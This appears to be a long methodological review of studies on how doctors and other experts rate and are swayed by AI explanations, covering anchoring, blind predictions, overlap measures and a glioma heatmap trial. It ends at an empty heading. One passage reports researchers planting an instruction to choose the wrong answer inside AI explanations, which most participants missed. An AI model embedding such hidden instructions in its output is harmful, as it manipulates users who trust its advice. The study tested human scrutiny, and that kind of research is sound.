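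Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between radiologists who saw only the suggestion, those who also saw a heatmap, and those who saw both a heatmap and a bar chart of the factors behind the suggestion. But a senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps and chosen the values in the charts, so the result may not apply to attributions from a real model. The radiologists also opened the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where they had one.

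*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the tumour-cell experiment to measure how much the AI's advice changed the experts' estimates. The experts had estimated the percentages alone, then again two weeks later with AI advice. In about 7% of cases, they changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. But they had no second session without AI, so some of these reversals may be the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge the same image twice.

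A common measure of how far someone moves towards a suggestion is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the final estimate is 50%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's suggestion, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's advice influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

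Adjusting a diagnosis after seeing the model's isn't necessarily a mistake. Averaging two independent estimates often gives a better answer than either alone, and the experts did become more accurate overall with the AI. But in a study of plausibility, this influence is a problem even when the advice is good, because if the model's answer has already changed what an expert thinks about the case, the expert's approval of its reasons is no longer independent of the model.

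### Less scrutiny after agreement

Recording a blind prediction does not ensure that the expert reads the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. The participants made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final prediction. They spent about half as long on the final prediction when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

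The researchers hid in some of the explanations an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown one of these explanations, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with the participants' first choices in all these trials, so they had little reason to read on. The participants were not experts, and the researchers conceded that they had hidden the instruction too well.

Some people interviewed for *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from AI explanations, were also happy to skip the explanation when the prediction was what they had expected. One said they might "not even waste my time" checking the explanation.

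In the Alzheimer's study, the experts had already reached the model's diagnosis in 43 of the 55 responses, so some of them may have approved its reasons after a glance. Others may have looked only for the measurements they had used themselves, a tendency that *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) calls "explanation confirmation bias". That paper's researchers admit that they did this too when they tried out their own text heatmaps, judging a map to be good if it highlighted the words they would have chosen.

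Many plausibility studies set out to measure whether an explanation matches the expert's own reasons, so judging an explanation by that match is not always an error. It becomes one when researchers treat the rating as a careful check of the model. Researchers could find out how many experts read closely by including a control explanation that gives the right diagnosis for irrelevant reasons.

### When the expert's own answer becomes the anchor

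Asking people for their own answer first can also make them reluctant to change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own findings first and could then revise them. The AI gave a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score for each finding, but no explanation.

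| | AI shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*For findings on which radiologists usually agree.

The overall agreement rates are so close partly because most dogs had few of the 33 findings, which makes it easy to agree that a finding is absent. The difference is clearer for findings the AI had flagged.

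The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were a little better at resisting wrong advice and a little worse at accepting correct advice, but these differences are small and uncertain with so few people. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. They also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. This suggests that ratings from studies with and without a blind prediction may not be comparable, although the radiologists rated usefulness rather than plausibility.

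Spillner and colleagues found much more switching. Their participants changed 43% of the choices that the AI disagreed with, but were less likely to switch if they had spent longer on their first choice. An expert who has studied a case for ten minutes may therefore be less likely to change their mind than someone who has glanced at it.

Attachment to a first answer can also affect how people use explanations. Rosbach and colleagues cite research on whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital, in which participants used explanations to justify their first decisions but kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. The same attachment may have caused some of the eight rejections in the Alzheimer's study. An expert whose diagnosis was the model's second choice would have seen a set of bars supporting that diagnosis.

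The design of a second mammography study makes it a poor test of blind prediction, although its evidence seems more dramatic. In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) showed 27 radiologists a random number and told them it was another radiologist's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram showed cancer. The radiologists gave their own estimate before seeing the image, then viewed it and estimated again.

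In the first of two experiments, the radiologists' first estimates closely followed the random number, with a correlation of 0.68. Their final estimates followed their first ones and were no better than chance at detecting cancer. Branch and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen case without cancer, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.46 in the first experiment and 0.48 in the second, but it rose to 0.71 when the radiologists in the second experiment got no number.

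The radiologists made their first estimate from a false report, without seeing the mammogram, so it was a guess rather than a diagnosis. The loss of accuracy is therefore mainly a reason not to show people somebody else's answer, which supports blind prediction.

The trials without the random number better test whether a person's own guess can act as an anchor. In these trials, a first estimate that was 10 points higher was associated with a final estimate about 3.4 points higher (p = 0.07), compared with 4.8 points in the trials with the random number. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment neither establishes nor rules out an effect of the radiologist's own guess. Some of the images also appeared for only a fifth of a second, and Branch and colleagues describe the study as a proof of principle.

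For research on plausibility, a blind prediction still seems worthwhile, despite the risk that experts will cling to their own answers. Researchers can detect this by comparing the ratings of experts who agreed with the model and those who did not, whereas they can't tell from the ratings alone whether experts anchored on the model's answer.

Researchers can also reduce or measure the effect of having experts answer first. A two-week gap, as in the tumour-cell experiment, gives experts time to forget their first answers, although they have to take part twice. Researchers can also ask a random half of the experts for a blind prediction and compare the two groups' ratings of the same explanations. The larger trial with 35 neurosurgeons collected answers in stages, so researchers could track how the surgeons' judgements changed.

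### Separate questions about a football shot

Researchers who don't collect blind predictions can still remove some of the ambiguity by asking about the model's answer and its reasons separately. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, for a model that estimates the chance that a football shot will score. They wanted to use the ratings to train a filter that would withhold predictions with poor explanations.

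The model used five features that people could see in a diagram of the shot, such as the distance to the goal and the position of the goalkeeper. The researchers computed the attributions with SHAP and drew them as arrows showing whether each feature raised or lowered the predicted chance of a goal. The 175 participants, recruited online, both watched and played football. Each rated 30 shots, so each of the 1,050 explanations received five ratings.

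For each shot, the participants answered three questions:

1. They saw the diagram and the predicted chance of a goal, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with the prediction.
2. On a new image that added the explanation, they rated how far it was "consistent with how you would explain the predicted probability of scoring".
3. They marked any features that they thought the model had used incorrectly.

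Suppose the model gives a shot a 12% chance of scoring and a participant thinks 40% is more realistic. The participant can rate the prediction 2 but still rate the explanation 4 because it includes the defender who was in the way. In the Alzheimer's study, an expert who disagreed with the prediction but found the explanation plausible could only have rejected the prediction, and the study would not have recorded their view of the explanation.

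The wording of the second question helps because it asks people to explain the model's number, whether or not they believe it. But if the model gives a shot at an open goal a 1% chance, there may be no good way to explain that number, so the explanation will get a low rating too.

The answers to the third question show why participants gave an explanation a low rating. They marked an average of 1.8 features as incorrect in explanations the researchers classed as low-quality, and 0.7 in the others. Ticking features is quicker than writing a comment, and ticks are easier to count, but a tick beside "distance to goal" doesn't show whether the arrow was too long or pointed the wrong way.

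Asking separate questions only partly solves the problem, because participants saw the model's estimate without first giving their own. The first question also told them how the estimate compared with the average shot. Someone who would have said 30% may find 12% reasonable after seeing it, and then find the reasons for it reasonable too. Asking participants for their own estimate first would have taken a few seconds per shot and let the researchers calculate the weight of advice.

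The ratings used in the experiments also make the participants look more unanimous than they were. Stradiotti and colleagues removed explanations whose ratings varied too much, such as one with scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Removing these and some participants left 718 of the 1,050 explanations for the experiments, although the released dataset covers them all. Discarding disputed explanations makes sense when training a filter, but not when estimating how plausible the explanations are, because the estimate should include the disputed ones. The researchers also dropped two participants who had not marked any feature as incorrect. These two may have been careless, or they may have thought the explanations were fine.

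The Alzheimer's study could have combined both methods by having the experts give a blind diagnosis, judge the model's diagnosis, and then rate its reasons on the assumption that the diagnosis was right. Each of the eight rejections would then have come with a rating of the reasons. But a blind diagnosis records only what the expert concluded. Two experts can both diagnose MCI, one from the memory scores and the other from the brain scan. To learn their reasons, researchers would also have to ask for them beforehand, as has been done with epilepsy doctors.

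## Epilepsy doctors who wrote their own explanation first

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight doctors to diagnose patients who had briefly lost consciousness and to explain each diagnosis in writing. The doctors saw explanations generated from a model only after they had written their own. We therefore know some of the doctors' reasons as well as their diagnoses.

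The doctors came from the epilepsy departments of two German hospitals. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their experience of diagnosing seizures at 4 on average and their experience with AI at 1.71. (Eight whole-number answers can't average 1.71 but seven can, so one doctor probably skipped the question.)

### Ten patients and three forms of explanation

The three main causes of a sudden loss of consciousness are epileptic seizures, syncope (fainting caused by a brief drop in blood flow to the brain) and psychogenic seizures, which look like epileptic ones but have psychological causes. The symptoms have often gone by the time a doctor sees the patient, so the diagnosis depends heavily on what the patient and witnesses remember. In *Validation of a Machine-Learning Clinical Decision Aid for the Differential Diagnosis*, the clinicians who first assessed such patients diagnosed only 70.5%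 of them correctly.

Liedeker and colleagues prepared reports on ten real patients, of whom four had epileptic seizures, three had syncope and three had psychogenic seizures. For each patient, the doctors chose a diagnosis, rated how sure they were, and wrote a concise explanation. They then saw three generated explanations. The table paraphrases a set of explanations for one patient with syncope. An EEG is a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

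| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribution-based | Syncope is very likely because the episodes happen only while standing or walking, and lying down helps. |
| Counterfactual | A psychogenic seizure would be most likely if there were clear triggers and the episodes varied a lot. An epileptic seizure would be most likely if the EEG showed signs of epilepsy and the episodes also began in other positions. |
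| Exclusion | An epileptic seizure is unlikely because there are no clear triggers and the EEG shows no signs of epilepsy. A psychogenic seizure is unlikely because there is no known psychiatric history and no uncoordinated movement. |

The model was a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to link risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms. LIME supplied the features for the attribution-based explanations, but the sentences did not mention its scores or the model. They read like a medical argument, so a doctor could judge whether it was sound without considering how the model worked.

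### Ratings on four statements

The doctors rated each explanation from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("fully applies") on four statements.

| Statement, shortened | Result |
|---|---|
| It is comprehensible | Medians above 3 for all three forms, with attribution-based explanations well ahead |
| It is plausible | Attribution-based explanations highest, the other two mostly in the lower part of the scale |
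| It is complete and contains the most important features | Attribution-based explanations moderate, the other two low |
| I would use a similar explanation with a colleague | Mostly low for all three |

Liedeker and colleagues published these results as box plots, without a table of averages. They say the attribution-based explanations scored significantly higher on comprehensibility and plausibility, but report no statistical test.

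Asking about several qualities separately can show that an explanation is easy to follow but medically weak, and averaging the answers removes that information. An explanation rated 5, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average as one rated 2 on everything, yet the first needs better reasons and the second may need rewriting altogether. Liedeker and colleagues also published a combined plot of all four ratings, which has this problem.

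The statement about completeness has doctors rate two things at once. A doctor with five reasons for a diagnosis might think that an explanation contains the two most important ones but is far from complete. A rating of 3 could then be a compromise between a 5 for including the most important reasons and a 1 for leaving out the rest.

Disagreement about the diagnosis probably explains few of the low ratings. No doctor gave a wrong diagnosis, though some gave none for two of the ten patients. In the Alzheimer's study, by contrast, every expert who rejected the model's diagnosis had misdiagnosed the patient. But Liedeker and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy or whether it diagnosed all ten patients correctly. The model also seems to have been trained on these ten cases, so its performance on them would be weak evidence of how well it diagnoses new patients.

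The three forms differed in content as well as type of reasoning. The attribution-based explanations contained two features and named the predicted diagnosis, while the other two forms contained four features and named only the alternatives. Liedeker and colleagues were surprised that the counterfactual and exclusion explanations scored lower for completeness, and wrote that all the explanations had the same number of features. But in their templates, the attribution-based explanations had half as many as the others. Doctors may have preferred the attribution-based explanations partly because they were shorter and more direct.

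The order may also have helped the attribution-based explanation. The doctors saw the explanations one after another, and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention varying the order. If they showed the three forms in the order they describe them, the attribution-based explanation always came first, when the doctor had just written their own reasons and had seen no other explanation of the case. Rotating the order from patient to patient would have prevented this.

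### What the doctors wrote and what they said later

The doctors most often explained a diagnosis by saying the case was typical of it. Ruling out the other diagnoses was the second most common pattern, and listing symptoms was the third. Many explanations combined two of these. None of the generated explanations could include a statement that the case was typical, because the templates had no place for one.

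The doctors often ruled out other diagnoses themselves but gave low ratings to generated explanations that did the same. A doctor can approve of this form of argument and still think a particular explanation offers too little evidence. The generated explanation in the table rules out a psychogenic seizure because two features are absent. One doctor wrote only that there were "no indications for differential diagnoses", a judgement that could rest on the whole report.

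The generated explanations may also have influenced the doctors' own. The doctors went through the patients one at a time, so from the second patient onwards they had already seen generated explanations that ruled out other diagnoses. Having them write about all ten patients before seeing any generated text would have avoided this.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading arguments written by language models swayed people's ratings of how plausible an answer to a question was. It compared ratings made with no argument, an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both. The raters were recruited online rather than for their expertise. The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study, so some of the difference could be due to the change of raters.

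After analysing the survey, Liedeker and colleagues interviewed the doctors for about 45 minutes each. They presented the results and asked why the doctors would not use the explanations with a colleague. The doctors said they had no information about the quality of the explanations or the certainty of the predictions, so they did not feel able to trust them. They also disliked getting the same three forms for every patient, because they expected explanations to depend on how complex or ambiguous the case was. Some wanted more information, such as graphics or statistics about similar patients, but others worried about getting too much.

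The complaint about reliability suggests that the doctors interpreted the fourth statement, "I would use a similar explanation", in different ways. It could mean that they would give the same reasons or that they would pass on an AI system's output. A doctor who is sure that a patient has syncope doesn't need to know the model's accuracy to tell a colleague that the episodes happen only while standing.

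The survey was anonymous and the interviews came after it, so the researchers presumably could not ask a doctor about a particular rating. The doctors were explaining a group result, perhaps with reasons they had not thought of when they gave their ratings. A comment box beside each rating would have recorded their reasons at the time.

### Features replaced to suit the experts

The biggest problem with the plausibility ratings is how Liedeker and colleagues chose the features. Medical experts had listed relevant features for each diagnosis. If one of LIME's top two features was not on the list, the researchers replaced it with a less important one from the list.

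Suppose LIME gives these scores for a patient whom the model diagnoses with syncope.

| Feature | LIME score | On the experts' list | Shown to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is over 60 | 0.30 | No | No |
| Episodes only while standing | 0.22 | Yes | Yes |
| First episode was recent | 0.15 | No | No |
| Lying down helps | 0.08 | Yes | Yes |

The doctor reads that syncope is likely because the episodes happen only while the patient is standing and because lying down helps. This explanation leaves out the feature with the most influence on the model and includes one with about a quarter of that influence. It still looks good because both of the features it mentions support the diagnosis.

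This automatically raises plausibility, because specialists have approved every reason before the doctors rate it. It also hides problems like the one an expert noticed in the Alzheimer's study, where the chart listed the patient's gender as a reason for the diagnosis. A filter like this would have removed gender from the explanation, but the model would have kept using it.

Three of the paper's authors worked in the same two departments as the participants. If they helped write the list, it may also have reflected the participants' shared training.

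Liedeker and colleagues do not say how often they replaced a feature, so we can't tell how much the rule affected the ratings. If they replaced features for most patients, the ratings mainly show that epilepsy doctors agree with a list written by medical experts. The paper describes the rule only for attribution-based explanations, so it may also have increased those explanations' lead over the other two forms.

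The researchers could have helped separate these possibilities with a control: for each patient, randomly pick two features from the experts' list that applied to the patient and put them in the same template. If doctors had rated those explanations just as highly, LIME's ranking would have added nothing to plausibility. The researchers could also have measured the effect of the replacements directly by showing half of the doctors LIME's original top two features.

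Developers may reasonably want a system to give only medically recognised reasons, but they can build this into the model rather than edit its explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find features that dermatologists use to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, and it lists those features as its explanation. The explanation is again plausible partly by design, but the listed features do determine the diagnosis. The list doesn't show how the network detected each feature.

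### From written reasons to a measure of overlap

Liedeker and colleagues collected the doctors' explanations partly to compare them with the generated ones, but the published comparison mainly covers the form of the explanations, such as whether they list symptoms or rule out other diagnoses. Researchers would have to compare the content to find out whether the doctors and the model relied on the same evidence.

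They can do this by *coding* the text, or assigning each reason to a category. The model's 36 features could serve as the initial categories, with others added for reasons that the model has no feature for. Two people should code the texts independently, without seeing the generated explanations, so that they don't interpret a vague phrase in the model's favour. How often they agree shows how much the result depends on the coder.

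Chanda and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × number of shared reasons / (number of reasons in the first list + number in the second)

The overlap score is 0 if two lists share nothing and 1 if they are identical. Liedeker and colleagues published two doctors' explanations for the patient with syncope in the table above. Both doctors mentioned that episodes occurred only while standing or walking. Doctor A also mentioned triggers and relief from lying down, while Doctor B mentioned relief from sitting down. The score depends on whether lying down and sitting down count as the same reason.

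| Comparison | Separate codes | Same code |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based explanation and doctor A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Attribution-based explanation and doctor B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Doctor A and doctor B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

One coding decision doubles the overlap with doctor B. Researchers should therefore write the coding rules before they calculate any results.

The codes also need to record what is claimed about a feature, such as whether it was present. Doctor A gave triggers as a reason for syncope, but the generated exclusion explanation included the absence of clear triggers. If the coders record only "triggers", they will count this contradiction as a match.

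Some of the doctors' reasons have no counterpart among the model's features. They most often explained a diagnosis by calling the case typical, and a phrase like "typical history" is a judgement about the whole case. If coders leave such phrases out when measuring overlap, they ignore much of what the doctors wrote, but if they include them, the generated explanation can never match them.

Dice also depends on how many reasons each explanation gives. When a doctor gives six reasons and the generated explanation has room for two, Dice cannot exceed 0.5, even if both are on the doctor's list. Researchers can also report the share of generated reasons that the doctor mentioned, which would be 100% here.

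A doctor who leaves out a reason may still have used it, especially if asked for a concise explanation. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) describes how much such instructions can matter, using hospital records in which professional coders had marked the text that supported each medical code. One team marked enough evidence to justify a code and averaged 11.3 passages per document. Another marked all the evidence and averaged 31.4. The teams also worked on partly different documents and under different coding rules, which may explain some of the difference. Still, an attribution that found all the evidence would look much less accurate against the first team's markings.

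Beckh and colleagues also checked cases in which the words a model highlighted did not overlap with the human evidence. In about half of them, the model had highlighted text with the same meaning elsewhere in the document. This share is approximate because two of the researchers, who had only basic medical knowledge, made the judgements. Exact word matching would have scored all of these cases as complete failures.

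### Choosing reasons from a list

Chanda and colleagues gave dermatologists a fixed list of features so that no free text had to be coded. In the first phase of their study, the dermatologists diagnosed images of skin without any AI, chose their reasons from the list, and marked where they saw each feature. This method is quick and makes the answers easy to compare, but doctors may choose reasons they would not have thought of themselves, and they cannot give reasons that are missing from the list.

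The overlap between the model's reasons and a dermatologist's averaged 0.27, which Chanda and colleagues call strong alignment. The overlap between two dermatologists for the same image averaged only 0.28. Without that second figure, a reader might have concluded that the model's reasons were poor. The median was close to zero in both comparisons, so in about half of the pairs the two lists of reasons had almost nothing in common.

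Much of this overlap depends on the diagnosis. It averaged 0.46 when the dermatologist and the model both diagnosed melanoma and 0.23 when they both diagnosed a harmless mole. The published averages imply that it was only about 0.04 when they disagreed, as expected when the list has separate features for each diagnosis. To compare reasons rather than diagnoses, researchers should report the cases with matching diagnoses separately, which requires a blind diagnosis.

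### More than one valid explanation

People can give different but valid reasons for the same decision, so an opinion paper by Herrewijnen and colleagues (2026) recommends that evaluations allow more than one reference explanation when a task is ambiguous or subjective. It cites *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of hate speech detection that shares three authors with the opinion paper.

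Muscato and colleagues used posts in which several people had each marked the words that justified their label. The average overlap between annotators, measured as intersection over union, was 0.35 in an English dataset and 0.67 in a Portuguese one. The Portuguese annotators were experts, and they also agreed more often on the labels.

There are several ways to combine such answers. Suppose three doctors explain a diagnosis of syncope.

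| Reason | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only while standing | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Lying down helps | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Clear triggers | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Quick recovery | No | No | Yes | 33% |

A majority reference keeps the first two reasons, a union keeps all four, and a graded reference weights each reason by its share. If a generated explanation names standing and quick recovery, its Dice coefficient is 0.5 against the majority and 0.67 against the union. It scores 1 if researchers compare it with each doctor's explanation and keep the best result, because it matches doctor 3's exactly.

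*HateXplain* (2020), which introduced the English dataset, uses a version of this last approach. It counts an explanation as a match if its overlap with any one person's markings is above 0.5. Matches therefore become easier to get as the number of people grows. If an explanation has a 30% chance of matching any one doctor and the chances are independent, it has a 94% chance of matching at least one of eight. Researchers can correct for this by scoring each doctor against the others in the same way and comparing the model's score with the doctors' scores.

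Muscato and colleagues conclude that models trained on graded or union references generally score better than models trained on a majority vote. Their results are less clear for plausibility, because in the Portuguese dataset the model trained on majority markings scored highest on all three plausibility measures. They also ran each setup with only one random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

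The argument for using several reference explanations is easiest to accept for hate speech, where people can reasonably disagree about the label itself. A patient's loss of consciousness, however, has a cause, and a doctor can name the right one for a bad reason. Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement comes from mistakes and unreliable annotators, but a union of the references treats those mistakes as valid reasons.

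In the melanoma study, at least two dermatologists annotated each mole or melanoma in the training data, and Chanda and colleagues kept every reason that any of them gave. One dermatologist had chosen "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that resembles melanoma, for most of the harmless moles. It became the model's most common reason for calling a mole harmless, although many of the dermatologists in the later study disagreed with it.

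Other specialists could check unusual reasons before they become part of a reference. The epilepsy study had up to 80 explanations written by doctors. The researchers could have mixed these with the generated ones and asked a new group of doctors to rate them all without knowing the source. The ratings would have shown which of the first group's reasons other doctors accepted, and how high specialists' explanations score on the same four statements.

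## Thirty-five neurosurgeons and whether plausible heatmaps win agreement

Doctors may be more willing to accept a model's answer when the explanation beside it looks right. If so, a plausible explanation of a wrong answer could harm patients. *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation*, the later trial of tumour grading, offers a way to check. In it, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain scans first without help, then after seeing a model's answer, and again after seeing its heatmap, which they also rated.

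Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *The XAI alignment problem* that researchers in explainable AI (XAI) should stop using plausibility as a criterion for explanations. The first versions contained no data. In a later version, they added a reanalysis of the trial because they knew of no other public dataset that recorded both how plausible people found an explanation and whether they agreed with the model.

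### Three grades for every scan

The model decided whether a glioma was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a lower-grade tumour. The surgeons were 21 residents, 2 fellows and 12 attending neurosurgeons, about 15% of the eligible people whom the researchers had contacted. The online survey showed each of them up to 25 scans in random order and repeated the same steps for each scan:

1. The surgeon graded the tumour alone.
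2. The survey revealed the model's grade, and the surgeon graded the tumour again.
3. The survey asked whether the surgeon wanted to see an explanation, then showed the heatmap.
4. The surgeon gave a final grade and rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

The rating question was almost the same as the one Jin and colleagues had put to six surgeons in the earlier study. All the heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which the researchers chose for its faithfulness rather than for how its maps looked to doctors. It had done best of 16 methods in the same kind of removal test that the earlier study used.

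The surgeons rated the heatmap in the same step as their final grade, so they may have scored it higher if they had sided with the model or lower if they had overruled it. A rating collected before the final grade would have been better evidence of what led to the decision.

The model's grade helped the surgeons more than its heatmap did. The surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the model's grade, and 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap. The last increase was not significant (p = 0.35). The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans (88%).

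The first increase is smaller than it looks. Two surgeons who stopped after two scans appear to improve from 67% to 100%, but the 67% includes a third scan they never finished. They also count as much in the average as surgeons who read all 25. Across all completed decisions, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.2% and then to 86.8%.

### From 875 decisions to 744 ratings

The surgeons made 759 final decisions, of which 744 have a heatmap rating and 15 do not. Twenty-nine of the 35 surgeons completed all 25 scans, which gives 725 decisions. The other six completed 2, 2, 2, 3, 8 and 17 scans, which adds 34. If all 35 had finished, there would have been 875 decisions.

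| Surgeon's final grade | Rated decisions | Average rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | 649 | 6.45 | 7 |
| Different from the model's | 95 | 3.82 | 4 |

The missing decisions probably matter little, because most belong to four people who left almost at once. The researchers also excluded anyone whose accuracy was 55% or lower when working alone. This removes people who clicked at random, but it could also remove weak readers, who might have been the easiest to persuade.

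The difference of 2.6 points is statistically significant. Jin and colleagues take it as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept a model's answer. But they call agreement a weak indicator of acceptance, because there were only two grades and a surgeon could easily reach the model's answer independently. The trial's report includes counts of how often this happened.

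| Stage | Agreed with the model | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 615 | 144 |
| After the model's grade | 659 | 100 |
| After the heatmap | 662 | 97 |

In at least 610 of the 662 final agreements, the surgeon had chosen the same grade before seeing any output from the model. The average of 6.45 therefore mostly reflects surgeons who already agreed with the model. They may have liked the heatmap because it supported the grade they had already chosen.

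Jin and colleagues argue that including these cases makes the gap between the two averages too small. They assume that surgeons who would have ignored the model anyway rated its heatmaps equally low whether or not their grade matched the model's. It seems more likely that surgeons who already agreed with the model gave higher ratings, in which case including them makes the gap too large.

### The causal estimate

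The reanalysis also estimates how much a plausible heatmap raises the probability of agreement. Jin and colleagues used a cut-off to divide the ratings into plausible and implausible. They then used logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict agreement from whether the surgeon found the heatmap plausible and how easy the scan was.

For each decision, a regression like this estimates the probability of agreement if the heatmap is plausible and if it is implausible. If these were 92% and 80%, the estimated effect for that decision would be 12 percentage points. The average effect over all decisions, called the *average treatment effect*, was positive in the reanalysis.

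The adjustment for easy scans is needed because these scans alone could make plausibility and agreement rise together. On an easy scan, the surgeon and the model are both likely to be right and therefore to agree, and the heatmap may also be easier to recognise.

But the adjustment uses the surgeons' average accuracy on each scan to measure how easy the scan is, and that average is a poor predictor of whether they would agree with the model. The table shows six of the 25 scans.

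| Scan | Model's grade | Agreed with the model at first | Agreed at the end | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 056 | Right | 97% | 100% | 7.27 |
| 325 | Right | 87% | 93% | 3.13 |
| 063 | Right | 48% | 68% | 6.10 |
| 099 | Right | 19% | 42% | 3.90 |
| 212 | Wrong | 17% | 33% | 4.13 |
| 270 | Wrong according to the dataset | 100% | 100% | 6.65 |

The surgeons were least accurate on scans 270 and 099, so the adjustment treats these as the two hardest. On scan 270, every surgeon agreed with the model from the start, giving the same supposedly wrong answer. On scan 099, only six of 31 surgeons initially agreed with the model.

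Ease is also the same for everyone who reads a given scan. On scan 063, 15 surgeons agreed with the model at first and 16 disagreed, but both groups get the same adjustment. The trial had recorded each surgeon's first grade, and including it in the regression would have dealt directly with the possibility that surgeons rate a heatmap highly because they already agree with the model.

The model's prediction could also affect both ratings and agreement. When the model predicted glioblastoma, heatmap ratings averaged 6.6 across scans and final agreement was 93%. When it predicted a lower grade, the figures were 5.1 and 75%. Glioblastomas often have a bright rim on scans with contrast dye, which may give a heatmap an obvious feature to mark. Some of the association between ratings and agreement may therefore come from differences between tumours.

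Surgeons' personal rating habits add to the uncertainty. One surgeon gave every heatmap a 10, while another averaged 1.04. Both had the same accuracy at all three stages, so nothing suggests that the heatmaps changed the first surgeon's decisions more than the second's. The significance test treats all 744 ratings as independent, although each surgeon contributed up to 25. Subtracting each surgeon's average from their ratings would remove the difference between generous and harsh raters.

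### The eight switches after the heatmap

Heatmaps could persuade a surgeon to agree with the model only in the 100 decisions where the surgeon still disagreed after learning the model's grade. In eight of these, the surgeon switched to the model's answer after seeing the heatmap, which corrected a mistake in six cases and introduced one in two. In five other decisions, the surgeon had agreed with the model but stopped agreeing after seeing the heatmap, so the heatmaps produced a net gain of only three agreements. The model's grade alone had already produced 44 switches.

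A direct test would compare the ratings in those eight decisions with those in the 92 where the surgeon kept disagreeing. The published reanalysis doesn't include this comparison, although its data are public. With only eight switches, the result would be imprecise. If the ratings varied about as much as in the rest of the trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend roughly two points in each direction. The surgeons also gave their ratings and final grades together, so even a large difference could mean they had adjusted their ratings to fit the switch.

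Also, five of the 25 scans account for 85 of the 100 disagreements, so one unusual heatmap could greatly affect any comparison.

Interviews with five of the surgeons suggest that a heatmap can match a surgeon's clinical judgement very well without winning agreement. One described going back to the scan after disagreeing with the AI. If the heatmap marked features this surgeon had already considered important, the surgeon said, "I typically stuck with my own opinion over the opinion of the AI". If it marked something new, the surgeon reconsidered and often switched.

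Another surgeon recalled changing a final grade after the heatmap drew attention to areas they had missed. The rating for such a heatmap depends on how the surgeon understands the question, because the heatmap differs from their judgement before the second look but may match their judgement afterwards. Researchers could ask separately whether the heatmap marked what the surgeon had already noticed and whether it showed anything relevant they had missed.

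A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer. Surgeons who still disagree after seeing the model's grade could randomly receive a heatmap that marks either medically relevant or irrelevant tissue. The researchers would compare how often each group switched to the model's grade. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 20%, they would need about 130 disagreements in each group. The trial produced 100 in total, but researchers could collect disagreements faster by choosing scans like 099 and 212, on which surgeons and the model often disagree.

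Other experiments have compared decisions with and without explanations. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. Digital Health Insights describes a study with a similar pattern, in which wrong AI answers reduced accuracy by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% without one.

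These experiments give better evidence that explanations can persuade people, because they varied whether an explanation appeared. They don't show that more plausible explanations persuaded more people, or that explanations do more harm than good overall. If the effects found by Khanna and colleagues applied to a model that is right 88% of the time, explanations would raise average accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points (0.88 × 4.3 − 0.12 × 4.6). Whether that gain justifies the extra mistakes people make when the model is wrong depends on how serious those mistakes are.

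### The argument against rewarding plausibility

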